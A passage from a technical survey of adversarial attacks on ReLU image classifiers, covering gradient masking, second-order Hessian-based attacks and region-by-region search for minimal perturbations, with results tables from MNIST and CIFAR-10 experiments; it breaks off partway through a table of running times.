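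| TinyImageNet, 11-layer | 11.32 | 7.44 | 11.30 | 7.44 | 7.94 | 4.22 |
| TinyImageNet, 11-layer with batch normalisation | 4.16 | 3.22 | 3.82 | 3.06 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| TinyImageNet, 50-layer | 19.78 | 3.36 | 18.24 | 2.88 | 2.02 | 0.36 |

Under FGSM, saturation mattered more than switching on seven of the eight networks, all but the 28-layer SVHN network. The FGSM figures somewhat exaggerate both effects, because the corrected attacks made extra attempts at the images that plain FGSM had missed. For PGD, the uncorrected attack made as many attempts as the corrected ones, from different random starts. Correcting only switching in PGD changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on every network, while correcting only saturation lowered it by as much as 6.2 points.

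PGD already deals with much of the switching by computing a new gradient after each small step. More steps do not help with saturation, because an attack with a zero gradient does not move, so its next gradient is also zero. For example, the 28-layer CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 22.6% under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The best smooth substitute for the ReLU reduced this to 15.8%, but changing the target class reduced it to zero.

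Saturation can also distort comparisons between networks. On CIFAR-10, a version of the small network with 16 times as many units per layer appeared 10.14 points more robust than the narrowest one under $\ell_2$ PGD, but only 0.41 points more robust after the corrections. Removing small weights from a network trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) appeared to reduce robust accuracy by more than 25 points, but the corrected drop was less than one point, so most of the original network's apparent robustness came from its large logits. The corrections had a much smaller effect on an adversarially trained network, lowering its accuracy under PGD from 65.58% to 64.82%.

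The two corrections together still miss some adversarial examples. For one MNIST network with a budget of 0.4, an exact method put the true robust accuracy at 52.40%. Plain PGD gave 54.96% and corrected PGD 54.09%, so the corrections closed about a third of the gap. Correcting switching produced most of the improvement on the MNIST networks in this test, but not on the CIFAR-10 networks. Attacks that search region by region can avoid using a gradient outside the region where it is exact.

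### Gradient masking

Researchers call such failures gradient masking. The network still has adversarial examples, but its gradients do not lead the attacker to them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term for a category of defences and showed how to get round them. The attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it with ordinary gradients, and uses the resulting images against the original. At a budget of 0.15, up to 71.25% of these images fooled a defended network.

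Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined from those accepted at ICLR 2018 relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They consider masking likely if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Other warning signs are an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget, and one that doesn't become more successful with a larger budget.

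Another sign is that an attacker without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access. Lee and Chandrakasan saw this on a small, undefended CIFAR-10 network. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 14.04% using the network's own gradients, and to 13.22% using those of a separately trained substitute.

Masking can also affect the margin loss. Its gradient is the gradient of the largest wrong logit minus that of the correct logit, and one of these can dominate the other. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found four defended CIFAR-10 models on which PGD was more successful when it raised the wrong logit and ignored the correct one. Inside a linear region, the full margin's gradient already gives the best direction for the margin, so the advantage must come from beyond the first kinks. Their attack therefore begins each run with one of the two terms and finishes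 with the full margin. On 6 of 17 defended models, it lowered robust accuracy by more than 2 points compared with the best single attack they had tried before.

Training can produce masking by accident. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. One network had an accuracy of 24.41% under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had a higher accuracy under PGD, 28.72%, but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.15%. Masking appeared in 7 of 10 training runs with these settings, and in none when the batch size was doubled.

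Li and colleagues detect gradient masking during training by calculating the Frank-Wolfe gap at the end of an attack. The gap rose sharply when masking appeared, and they recommend adding random noise to the training images whenever it exceeds a threshold. The check takes little compute, but a small gap does not rule out masking, because a saturated loss also has a gap close to zero.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found that weighting training images differently in the cross-entropy loss could cause gradient masking that was hard to detect without rescaling the logits. The evaluator has to search for a suitable scale, which adds computation to the attack.

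To defend against attackers who see only a model's output scores, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a new random positive number for each query. This leaves the prediction unchanged but makes the scores fluctuate. In principle, an attacker who receives accurate probabilities for at least three classes can cancel this number by dividing one difference of log-probabilities by another, as the DLR loss does with logits.

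The problem extends beyond image classifiers with a single forward pass. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work showing that software can return incorrect gradients for defences that first clean the image with a diffusion model. It concludes that no single procedure yet detects masking across deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agent-based systems. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same mistake in research on attacks that reconstruct training data. Researchers used fixed attacks to test defences that changed the gradients those attacks needed, and some of the apparent privacy disappeared once the attacks were adapted.

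## Whether second derivatives make attacks cheaper

Second derivatives describe how the gradient changes as the input moves, so computing them might let an attacker take fewer steps, but on ReLU networks they have rarely saved computation. Inside a linear region, the curvature from the softmax hardly affects the best direction. The exact Hessian also omits the kinks between regions, which matter more over the length of an attack.

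### The price of a second-order step

A second-order attack builds a quadratic model of the change in the loss around the current input,

$$Q(\delta)=g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

and uses it to choose the next step. It needs only products of $H$ with vectors. According to Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, an exact product takes one forward and two backward passes, compared with one of each for a gradient. The cheaper alternative is the finite difference $(g(x+hv)-g(x))/h$, which takes one additional gradient, because the attack already has $g(x)$. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) makes this substitution in an attack with a penalty on the gradient. The attack then computes two gradients per step instead of one, and takes much less time and memory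 than with the exact Hessian.

Each step of Newton's method solves $Hs=g$ for $s$. The conjugate gradient method does this with one Hessian-vector product per iteration. In exact arithmetic, it needs at most as many iterations as $H$ has distinct nonzero eigenvalues, so at most nine for a ReLU network with ten classes and 999 for one with 1,000 classes. With ten classes, one Newton step can therefore take as much computation as ten steps of PGD.

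L-BFGS avoids these products by reusing the gradients of earlier steps. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that L-BFGS accepts a step only if the function has fallen far enough and its slope along the step has risen far enough. To raise the loss, an attacker must use L-BFGS to minimise the negative loss. Inside a linear region the slope of the negative loss never rises, so the search for a step length cannot end before it crosses a kink. Szegedy and colleagues avoided this problem in 2013 by minimising the target-class loss, which is convex inside a region.

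### Newton's step inside a linear region

Setting the derivative of $Q$ to zero would give $\delta=-H^{-1}g$, but $H$ has no inverse because most of its eigenvalues are zero. The pseudo-inverse $H^{+}$ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the others, and $-H^{+}g$ is the shortest step to a point where the derivative is zero. Inside a region $Q$ is convex, so that point is a minimum, while the attacker wants a maximum. In the two-input example, the step moves the point (1, 0.5) to (1.41, 0.36) and raises the margin from 1 to 2.37, which makes the prediction safer.

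Second-order attacks therefore use $+H^{+}g$, which raises the loss. With two classes, $H$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue and the gradient is its eigenvector, so $H^{+}g$ is the gradient divided by that eigenvalue. In the example, $H^{+}g$ is (−0.81, 0.27) divided by 1.97, or (−0.41, 0.14). Once the attacker scales this step to a fixed length, it is the same step the gradient alone would give.

With more classes, the two directions differ, and the closed form of $H$ shows how. The right-hand side of $Hs=g$ is $J^{\top}(p-e_y)$, and

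$$\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)\Big(-\frac{e_y}{p_y}\Big)=p-e_y .$$

Any step that lowers the correct logit by $1/p_y$ relative to every other logit therefore solves the equation. If the gradients $w_i$ of the leads $m_i=z_y-z_i$ are linearly independent, there are no other solutions, and $H^{+}g$ is the shortest step that reduces every lead by $1/p_y$. But an attacker needs to make only one lead negative, and reducing all of them equally wastes part of the allowed perturbation.

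Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 1, the first class is correct, and the rows of the Jacobian are perpendicular and of equal length. To reach the decision boundary, a perturbation along the gradient must be 4% longer in the $\ell_2$ norm than the shortest one, and a perturbation along $H^{+}g$ must be 15% longer. With ten classes and the same kind of Jacobian, a perturbation along $H^{+}g$ must be 34% longer than the shortest one.

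Nor does $H^{+}g$ maximise the quadratic model. Let $\gamma_i$ be the gradient's component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The step $H^{+}g$ has components $\gamma_i/\lambda_i$, so it favours the directions with the least curvature. The largest value of $Q$ within an $\ell_2$ budget lies at

$$\delta=(\mu I-H)^{-1}g,\qquad \delta_i=\frac{\gamma_i}{\mu-\lambda_i},$$

where $\mu$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue by an amount that depends on the budget. This step favours the directions with the most curvature. Suppose the gradient has a component of 1 along each of two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. The gradient is 45 degrees from the leading eigenvector. For a budget of 1.08 the best step is only 22 degrees from it, but $H^{+}g$ is 76 degrees away. Inverting the Hessian turns the attack in the wrong direction.

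### Nine dimensions instead of 3,072

An attacker can solve the problem inside a region without second derivatives. As long as no unit switches, the loss depends on the perturbation only through the leads:

$$L(x+\delta,y)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-m_i-w_i^{\top}\delta}\Big).$$

Any part of $\delta$ that is perpendicular to all the $w_i$ uses up some of an $\ell_2$ budget without changing the loss. The best perturbation therefore has the form $\delta=Bc$, where the columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the $w_i$. There are at most $K-1$ of them, so the problem becomes

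$$\max_{\|c\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-m_i-(B^{\top}w_i)^{\top}c}\Big).$$

For CIFAR-10, $c$ has nine entries instead of 3,072. One forward pass and nine backward passes give all the $w_i$, and the remaining search does not use the network. This takes about half the computation of a Newton step that needs nine iterations to solve. If the attacker only wants a wrong prediction, the search is unnecessary, because DeepFool's formula gives the distance to each hyperplane.

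The reduction can fail when pixel bounds or the region's boundaries restrict the other directions, because the best perturbation may then lie outside the nine-dimensional space. It can also fail under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, because the FGSM step is usually not parallel to the gradient. The small size of the regions is a more serious limit. By the ExactLine counts, an attack crosses many regions, so an exact solution for the first one covers only a small part of the attack's path.

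### Hessian attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Yao and colleagues tested the inverted Hessian in 2018. They compared attacks that take a single step along $g$ with attacks that take a single step along $H^{-1}g$, which they approximated with the conjugate gradient method. Each kind had an $\ell_\infty$ version, which takes the sign of the direction, and an $\ell_2$ version, which scales it to a fixed length. The CIFAR-10 network had four convolutional layers, and the budgets were 0.02 in $\ell_\infty$ and 1.2 in $\ell_2$. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, and the budgets were 0.1 and 2.8. The table gives the accuracy of the undefended networks in per cent:

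| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.46 | 99.32 |
| FGSM | 15.25 | 60.37 |
| FGSM, ten steps | 4.46 | 77.27 |
| Hessian, $\ell_\infty$ | 29.64 | 82.04 |
| Gradient, $\ell_2$ | 12.37 | 14.32 |
| Hessian, $\ell_2$ | 22.93 | 33.21 |

The Hessian attacks were weaker than the one-step gradient attacks in the same norm on both datasets. They were also weaker on the ten networks that Yao and colleagues had trained further on adversarial examples. Yao and colleagues' figures do not support their statement that the second-order attack looks good on MNIST. The MNIST results are also less reliable because ten steps of FGSM did worse than one, a result that Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of gradient masking.

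The comparison also favors the Hessian attacks because it does not give every attack the same number of passes through the network. If the solver ran for nine iterations, a Hessian attack took about as much computation as ten-step FGSM, which left an accuracy of 4.46% on CIFAR-10 instead of 29.64%. The only curvature the Hessian attacks used came from the softmax.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the low rank of $H$ creates numerical problems, which they hoped to reduce by preconditioning (rescaling the equations before solving them). Low rank alone should not stop the solver, because $Hs=g$ has a solution. But the nonzero eigenvalues depend on the probabilities of the wrong classes. When the network is confident, these probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, which makes the solver slow and sensitive to rounding. The second explanation is that an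 attack should move the input towards the decision boundary instead of just maximising the loss. The formula for $H^{+}g$ supports this, since it gives a step that reduces all the leads equally, regardless of which boundary is nearest.

### Checking the step instead of computing curvature

Later in 2018, *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues) left the Hessian out of its attack on ReLU networks. The attack lowers $z_y-z_i$ for a chosen wrong class $i$, and this difference has no curvature inside a region. After each step, the attack compares the actual change in $z_y-z_i$ with the change that the gradient predicted. If the ratio of actual to predicted change is above 0.9, the attack allows a longer step next time, and if it is below 0.5, the attack shortens the step. The two changes can differ only if units switch or the image reaches a pixel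 limit, so the test mostly measures the effect of kinks. The test needs only the forward pass that the attack makes anyway.

On VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, this attack was up to 37.5 times faster than Carlini and Wagner's and found perturbations of about the same size. DeepFool was faster still, but its perturbations were larger. Adapting the step length was mainly a convenience, because a fixed length tuned by hand worked about as well.

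Yao and colleagues tested a second-order version on two CIFAR-10 networks with Swish, a smooth activation function that makes the logits curve. On the convolutional network, three steps reduced accuracy to 10.73% with the Hessian and 12.45% without it. After ten steps, the figures were 0.44% and 0.46%. A fourth first-order step reduced accuracy to 5.53%, so it helped far more than adding the Hessian to the first three. It probably also took less computation, since each second-order step needs several Hessian-vector products to solve its quadratic problem. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the additional computation could limit the method's usefulness.

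### Averaging over the kinks

To include the kinks in a Hessian, an attacker can smooth the function first. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, replace the value at each point with an average over Gaussian noise around it, which spreads the sharp bend at each kink over a neighbourhood. Averaging the ordinary Hessians of a logit would not work, because they are all zero. Torop and colleagues instead prove that the Hessian of the smoothed function $\bar f$ is

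$$\nabla^2\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{E}\big[\eta\,\nabla f(x+\eta)^{\top}\big],$$

where $\eta$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each input. The formula measures how the gradient varies with the displacement, so it requires only gradients.

The smoothed Hessian describes the network well on average. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, Torop and colleagues predicted a logit at random points within a distance of 0.25 of an input. The mean squared error was 0.30 with the plain gradient, 0.013 with a smoothed gradient, and 0.00098 with a smoothed gradient and Hessian. The kinks therefore produce substantial curvature over this distance.

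In attacks, the smoothed Hessian helped much less. The attack minimised each model of the predicted class's probability within an $\ell_2$ budget and took one step. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 predictions that did not change:

| Budget | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient | Smoothed gradient and Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.2 | 51.5 | 42.0 | 38.5 |
| 0.3 | 41.0 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
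| 0.4 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| 1.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

Most of the improvement came from smoothing the gradient. The Hessian added between 1 and 3.5 percentage points at the smaller budgets and made the attack worse at the largest. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network is too complex over that distance for a quadratic model. The smoothed Hessian included curvature from both the kinks and the softmax, because the attack smoothed a probability. They also report that it beat the unsmoothed Hessian, which contains only the softmax part.

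The two smoothed attacks can use the same gradients, so adding the Hessian to an attack that already smooths the gradient takes few extra passes. But the plain attack computes only one gradient, while the number of samples that guarantees an accurate smoothed Hessian grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With that much computation, an attacker could run many steps of PGD.

In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) also average gradients over noise, although they call their method a second-order attack. They approximate the leading eigenvector of the Hessian with gradients at randomly shifted points, then follow the average of those gradients, which is a first-order attack on a smoothed loss. On an MNIST network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4 left accuracy at 92.8%, while the averaged gradient reduced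 it to zero.

When the attack used the same norm as the training, averaging gradients lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points on that type of network, and Li and colleagues saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10. They attribute the large gains to training that flattens the loss around each image, which makes ordinary gradients of little use to the attack. The averaged attack computes several gradients per step, so it uses more passes through the network than PGD with the same number of steps.

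### Curvature-based starting points

The clearest saving in a comparison with matched compute comes from Lee and Chandrakasan, who used curvature only to choose where PGD starts. One version draws a random direction $d$, estimates $Hd$ by a finite difference and starts in the direction of $Hd$. This is one step of power iteration, which turns a random vector towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The other makes a single BFGS update and starts from the resulting step. Either method takes two gradient evaluations to choose a start.

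On the 28-layer CIFAR-10 network with excessive weight decay and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, PGD from a random start left an accuracy of 7.11% after five gradients. Using two of the five gradients to find the start and three for PGD left 4.82% with power iteration and 3.60% with BFGS. The gain is only in speed, since a long run of ordinary PGD also breaks this network. These starts save less computation on networks that a few steps of PGD already break.

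Curvature may not be the main reason for the improvement. In 3,072 dimensions, a random start has only about 5% of its length in the nine-dimensional space where the loss can change inside a region. $Hd$ lies entirely in that space if no unit switches between the two points of the finite difference. But the gradient does too, and it takes one backward pass and points uphill. $Hd$ is as likely to point downhill as uphill, because $d$ and $-d$ are equally likely, which may be why the BFGS start did better. After one update from a standard start, the BFGS step is a weighted sum of two gradients, so it resembles two PGD steps with better-chosen lengths.

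Whether kinks affect these starts depends on the distance between the points where they compare gradients. Kinks probably do affect the BFGS version, because it sets its step length by the size of the perturbation budget. PGD with a long first step along the gradient would be a useful control, since it might achieve much of the same reduction in computation without estimating curvature.

### Quadratic models solved by Frank-Wolfe

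Tsiligkaridis and Roberts maximise $Q$ within the budget, so their attack does not step in the wrong direction as Newton's method does. They apply the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to the quadratic model instead of the loss. Inside a linear region, the algorithm's steps never lower $Q$, because $Q$ is convex there and so lies on or above its tangents. With forward differences, $N$ iterations require $N+1$ gradient evaluations.

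The method is closer to a first-order attack than its name suggests. The gradient of the quadratic model at a trial perturbation $v$ is $g(x)+Hv$, and the finite difference turns this into

$$\Big(1-\frac1h\Big)g(x)+\frac1h\,g(x+hv).$$

If $h=1$, the first term disappears and the attack follows the gradient at its current trial point, exactly as the Frank-Wolfe attack of Chen and colleagues does. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts set $h$ between 0.95 and 1.25 when they used the method in training. At $h=1.15$, the mixture is 13% the original gradient and 87% a gradient slightly beyond the trial point. The "curvature" therefore includes every kink between the image and that point.

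One experiment compared three iterations of the quadratic attack, which use four gradients, with ten steps of PGD, which use ten. On networks trained for robustness, the quadratic attack was slightly more successful in the $\ell_2$ norm. On ordinary networks it was much less successful. The experiment did not include PGD with four steps, so it does not show how much of the saving comes from the quadratic model. A few steps of PGD may also be enough on robust networks, where the gradient changes more slowly.

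Their theoretical guarantee adds little for ReLU networks. It bounds the difference between the loss under the best attack and the loss under the quadratic attack by

$$2\varepsilon\|g\|_q+2\varepsilon^2\|H\|_{p,q}+\frac{\varepsilon^3M}{3},$$

where $\|g\|_q$ is the norm that gives the largest first-order gain per unit of budget, $\|H\|_{p,q}$ measures the size of the Hessian, and $M$ bounds the third derivatives. The proof requires three continuous derivatives, which a ReLU network does not have at its kinks. Even for an exactly linear loss, where the quadratic attack is optimal, the bound still allows a difference of twice the largest possible gain.

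### Krylov-subspace attacks

*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) returns to the inverted Hessian, approximating $H^{-1}g$ by a weighted sum of $g$, $Hg$, $H^2g$ and so on. These vectors span a Krylov subspace, and each additional dimension requires computing one more gradient. The paper derives the step by setting the derivative of the quadratic model to zero but omits the minus sign, so the step leads away from the model's minimum.

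The reported results for the Krylov attack are strong. At a budget of 8/255, an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks had an accuracy of 42.86% under 20-step PGD, 40.59% under AutoAttack and 38.19% under the Krylov attack. A flaw in the derivation would not invalidate these figures, because an adversarial example within the budget is valid however the attacker found it. The MNIST results are harder to accept. One-step FGSM at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of an undefended 18-layer network to 0.07%, while the small MNIST network of Yao and colleagues kept an accuracy of 60.37% at more than three times that budget.

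The subspaces seem too large for softmax curvature to explain the results. Inside a linear region, the vectors $g, Hg, H^2g,\dots$ span at most nine dimensions for a ten-class network. Qian and colleagues report between 22 and 243 dimensions on CIFAR-10, depending on how accurately they solve the equation. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the limit is 99, they report 221 to 2,196. The extra dimensions must come from kinks or numerical errors.

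The attack worked best when the finite-difference factor $h$ was below $10^{-5}$, which is small enough to make numerical errors likely. For a CIFAR-10 gradient of length 1, such a factor shifts a typical pixel by at most about $2\times10^{-7}$, only three times the spacing between 32-bit numbers just below 1. The attack may therefore follow a mixture of the gradient and noise.

Qian and colleagues compare their attack with PGD by counting iterations instead of passes through the network. They write that their attack needs fewer than four iterations, compared with 7 or 20 for PGD. But at the lowest accuracy they recommend, the subspace has 65 dimensions on CIFAR-10, so one iteration takes about 67 gradients, more than three full runs of 20-step PGD. In *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the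 number of iterations may not fully measure the computation required, and report that their attack took an hour longer than AutoAttack on all of CIFAR-10.

The 2024 paper justifies its choice of solver on the grounds that the Hessian is not symmetric. Inside a region, the Hessian is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter, so the simpler conjugate gradient method would work. However, rounding or kinks can make an estimate of the Hessian asymmetric.

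### Conjugate directions without extra gradients

The conjugate gradient method can also attack the network directly, without solving Newton's equation. Each step then follows

$$s_t=g_t+\beta_t\,s_{t-1},$$

where $s_{t-1}$ is the previous direction and the weight $\beta_t$ depends on how the gradient has changed since the last step. The attack already has both gradients, so it pays nothing extra for this information. The gradients also lie a full step apart, so the difference between them includes any kinks that the step crossed.

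Yamamura, Sato and colleagues built an attack on this rule in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) and tested it on a large set of defended models. On most of them, it found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD in fewer iterations. They chose the method because it works well on functions that curve much more in some directions than in others, but they attribute the improvement to a more varied search. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also attributes the attack's success to the variety of outputs it visits. The conjugate gradient attack gets this variety within a single run, whereas other methods get it by restarting from different points or aiming at different classes.

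## Searching region by region, and the cost of certainty

A gradient describes the network exactly only within one linear region. An attacker can therefore search one region at a time, since the smallest adversarial perturbation within a region is the solution to a standard optimisation problem. A network has far too many regions to search them all, so the attacker has to choose a few and may miss the one with the smallest perturbation overall. Anyone who wants to be certain that no smaller perturbation exists must find a way to rule out the remaining regions.

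### The smallest perturbation inside one region

Take the region around some point $x'$, which need not be the original image $x$. Inside it, the correct logit's lead over class $i$ is an affine function $w_i^{\top}u+c_i$ of the input $u$, and one inequality for each hidden unit describes the region. The smallest perturbation that moves $x$ into this region and makes the prediction wrong in favour of class $i$ solves

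$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i^{\top}(x+\delta)+c_i\le0,\quad x+\delta\in Q(x'),\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

All the constraints are linear, so finding the smallest perturbation in the $\ell_2$ norm is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ norms give linear programs once extra variables are added. For $\ell_\infty$, the solver minimises one bound $t$ and requires $-t\le\delta_k\le t$ for every pixel. For $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute changes, each pixel gets its own bound $t_k$ and the solver minimises the sum of these bounds. An untargeted attack solves one program for each wrong class and keeps the smallest perturbation.

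If the region contains no misclassified point, the program has no solution. Otherwise the result is exact, and the smallest result over all regions is the smallest adversarial perturbation of the whole network. The two-input example has only four regions, so it can be solved completely. From the point (1, 0.5), with the first class correct, the $\ell_2$ solutions are:

| Triangle | Nearest point with a margin of zero or less | Distance |
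|---|---|---|
| Right (both units on) | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.316 |
| Top ($h_1$ on, $h_2$ off) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.354 |
| Bottom ($h_1$ off, $h_2$ on) | (0.625, 0.375) | 0.395 |
| Left (both units off) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The smallest distance, 0.316, is the one that DeepFool's formula gave earlier, because its step happened to end in the region where it started.

### Why the next region is hard to choose

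Suppose an attacker has solved only the left triangle and wants to improve on the distance of 0.5. The solution lies on the triangle's edge at (0.5, 0.5), so the obvious next step is to cross into a neighbouring region. Both kinks meet at that point, so there are three neighbours to choose from. In this example, all three contain better solutions, but only one contains the best.

In an image space the ambiguity is far worse. The solution typically lies where many of the region's inequalities hold with equality. If $k$ independent kinks meet at a point, they separate $2^k$ regions, so 20 kinks separate more than a million. Croce and Hein therefore rejected this approach in 2018. They added that even an attacker who could check every neighbour would need another method if all of them were worse.

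Their attack chooses regions at random instead. It starts from a perturbation found by DeepFool, which usually overshoots the decision boundary, and shortens it by binary search. It also solves the region that contains the original image, which sometimes already holds the best perturbation. Then it alternates between an exploration step and a local step. The exploration step draws random points around ten stored perturbations, each at most 1.5 times as long as the best so far, and solves the region containing each point. The local step does the same around the best perturbation only. The search radius shrinks each round. With the published settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 points per image and never solves the same region twice.

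The attack draws the distance of each random point uniformly between zero and the radius. Drawing points uniformly from the ball's volume would be a mistake because, in as many dimensions as an MNIST image has, half of them would lie in the outermost 0.1% of the radius. The attack is more likely to search large regions, since they are more likely to contain a random point. Croce and Hein consider this an advantage, because searching large regions covers more of the input space with a limited number of programs.

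### How close the search comes to the optimum

To find out how good the results were, Croce and Hein computed the true smallest $\ell_2$ perturbations for 50 MNIST test images with an exact method. They used two small networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 units and one with layers of 50 and 15 units. The table gives the length of each attack's perturbations divided by the smallest possible length:

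| Attack | 50 units, mean | 50 units, worst | 65 units, mean | 65 units, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| DeepFool | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| L-BFGS | 1.27 | 2.29 | 1.02 | 1.35 |

The region search found the optimum for all 50 images on both networks. It took about two seconds per image on the first and less than half a second on the second, while the exact method took more than 1,000 seconds per image. Croce and Hein warn that their own implementation of the exact method may be slow. The gradient attacks found perturbations that were close to optimal on average, but on its worst image each attack's perturbation was at least a third longer than the optimum.

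On larger networks, there was no exact answer to compare with. Croce and Hein trained 18 fully connected networks with 1,024 to 10,240 hidden units on three datasets. On 16 of the networks, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were on average 1.3% to 9.0% longer than those the search found. But the search did not always find the optimum. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's perturbation was at least 5% shorter for 79 of 1,000 images. After the search was restarted from its own results, for up to seven runs in total, it found a shorter perturbation than Carlini and Wagner's for 24 of those 79 images, and its results were still improving when the runs ended.

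### Solving the program without storing it

The 2018 attack wrote out every inequality and passed the optimization problem to a commercial solver, which is impractical for large networks. Croce and colleagues handled networks of up to 2.8 million units by solving the dual problem, in which the unknowns are multipliers on the constraints instead of pixel values.

Write the region's inequalities and the condition for a wrong prediction together as $Az\le b$, where $z=x+\delta$ is the perturbed image. Each row of $A$ gets a price $\mu_j\ge0$. For given prices, the best image is easy to calculate:

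$$z=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x-A^{\top}\mu\big).$$

The image starts at $x$, and each constraint pushes it in proportion to its price. The simplest method then adjusts the prices in small steps of size $\eta$,

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\mu+\eta\,(Az-b)\big),$$

so the price of a constraint rises as long as the image violates it and falls towards zero when there is room to spare. Croce and colleagues use an accelerated version of this method.

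The attack uses the matrix $A$ only in products with vectors, so it computes $Az$ as a Jacobian-vector product and $A^{\top}\mu$ with a backward pass, without storing $A$.

The dual also provides a test for when to give up on a region. For any feasible values of the dual variables, the dual objective is a lower bound on the smallest squared distance in the region. Once this bound exceeds the squared length of the best perturbation so far, the region cannot contain an improvement and the solver stops. Otherwise it runs for 500 iterations, which gives only a rough solution. The roughness does no harm because the attack then runs the resulting image through the real network and, if the prediction is still correct, tries moving slightly further along the same line. Together with the move to a graphics processor, these changes made the solver about 1,000 times faster.

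Croce and colleagues also changed how the attack chooses regions. For each of several likely wrong classes, it starts from the nearest training image that the network assigns to that class and moves towards the original image until it reaches the decision boundary. It then draws random points close to the best solution so far, mostly on the side facing the original. It checks 400 or 500 regions from each start. The attack never follows the gradient of the loss, so a saturated softmax does not prevent it from working.

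Some regions were surprisingly long. In networks for traffic signs, a single region could contain two images on the decision boundary that looked clearly different. This is consistent with the ExactLine counts, in which a change of 1/255 per pixel crossed dozens of kinks, because a polytope in thousands of dimensions can be very thin in the FGSM direction and long in others.

### What region search found and what it cost

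The largest difference appeared on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Croce and colleagues attacked it in the $\ell_2$ norm on 500 test images. The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack, in per cent. PGD used 10,000 random restarts per image, and Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for 100,000 iterations.

| $\ell_2$ budget | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool | Region search |
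|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8 | 88.8 | 94.8 | 73.6 |
| 1.5 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 93.2 | 25.8 |
| 2.0 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 91.8 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 24.8 | 53.8 | 90.4 | 0.4 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 46.8 | 84.8 | 0.0 |

At a budget of 2.0, the network kept 53.6% accuracy against the best of the other attacks but 3.2% against the region search. An ordinarily trained network had 0.2% accuracy at the same budget, so almost all of the apparent robustness there came from gradient masking. At a budget of 1.5, an earlier evaluation that combined the best results of 11 attacks found 35% accuracy, while the region search alone left 25.8%.

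On CIFAR-10 the gradient attacks needed no such correction. Croce and colleagues attacked three networks with over 375,000 units at five budgets each, and compared every attack with the best result for that network and budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack was on average 0.4 percentage points behind the best result, and at most 1.8. The region search was 0.6 points behind on average, and at most 1.4. PGD was 5.2 points behind on average and up to 20.4, even with 10,000 restarts. On the network with 2.8 million units, the region search and PGD with 1,000 restarts were never more than three points apart, although this test used only 100 images.

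Croce and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks were simply less robust, so that even weak attacks could find nearly optimal perturbations. The comparison of running times supports using the weaker attacks first. For 500 images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using one graphics processor, the times were:

| Attack | Total time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | under 1 minute | about 0.1 seconds |
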